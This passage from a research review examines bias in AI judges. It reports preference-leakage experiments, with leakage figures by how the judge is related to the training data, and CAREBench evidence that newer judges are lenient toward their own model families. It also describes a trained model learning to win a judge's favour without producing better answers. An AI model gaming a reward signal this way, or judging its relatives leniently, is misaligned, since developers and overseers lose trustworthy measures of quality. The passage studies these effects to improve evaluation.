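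*FairJudge* (2026) uses consistency rewards more broadly, to encourage judgments that stay stable across evaluation settings. The same approach could be applied to source labels by rewarding the judge only when it picks the right response under both labellings. The results from *J1* suggest that this would make verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate.

### When the judge's relatives write the training data

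A judge's preferences can also reach a model through its training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of a smaller model, the students, on each set, then had the three large models judge the students against one another. For each pair of students, they calculated:

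leakage = (win rate from the student's own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

They averaged this over the two students. If the average win rate is 50%, leakage of 23.6% means that a student wins 61.8% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38.2% when the rival's teacher does. These are the results for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

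| How the judge is related to the training data | Leakage |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote it | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote it | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote it | 8.9% |
| A model from an older or newer series of the family wrote it | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose between two responses | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to preference training. Even when a judge only picks winners, the student learns a little of that judge's preferences.

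Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama but large whenever Gemini was one of the two judges. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences, in which case using one to check the other's students would not reveal leakage. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, the newer models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were still modestly more lenient towards models from their own families, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate.

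Blinding can't prevent leakage, because the judges recognised their own students with accuracy around chance or below. A small text classifier, by contrast, identified the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. The judges apparently respond to the students' style. Rewriting responses to neutralise style cut leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, but between Llama and Gemini only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

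A second test used pairs of responses that people had judged, each with one response from a student model of GPT-4. It measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the student's response than the other one. The difference was 17.8 points, and paraphrasing didn't reduce it. Calibrating on held-out data cut it to 7.3 points. As with pass rates, calibration corrects an average tendency and can leave individual verdicts wrong.

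When a developer uses the same judge for training and evaluation, the model learns to produce answers that the judge scores highly, so its scores from that judge will rise even if its answers are no better. The developer may then mistake this leakage for progress.

### Whether the correction reaches the trained model

Few of these corrections have been tested on the model that training produces. Liu and colleagues tested theirs on both the reward model and the trained model. *Judging the Judges* also trains models on its combined rewards, and acknowledges that these models inherit any bias the judges share. The experiments by Zhou, Wang and Whitehouse and their colleagues measure only the judge or reward model. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which warns judges about a bias or asks them to reconsider their verdicts, does the same.

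Better judging doesn't improve training by a proportional amount. RRM raised benchmark accuracy by 3.5 points and the trained model's win rate by 19 points, but Gondara and colleagues found no detectable harm from training on one judge's position-biased picks. A bias matters in training to the extent that it correlates with a feature the model can learn to produce, and a judge's average accuracy doesn't measure that correlation.

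None of these experiments measured how source labels affect a trained model. To test this directly, researchers could collect verdicts on the same pairs with and without model names visible, then use each set to train a reward model and then a language model. People who don't know which language model is which could then compare their answers.
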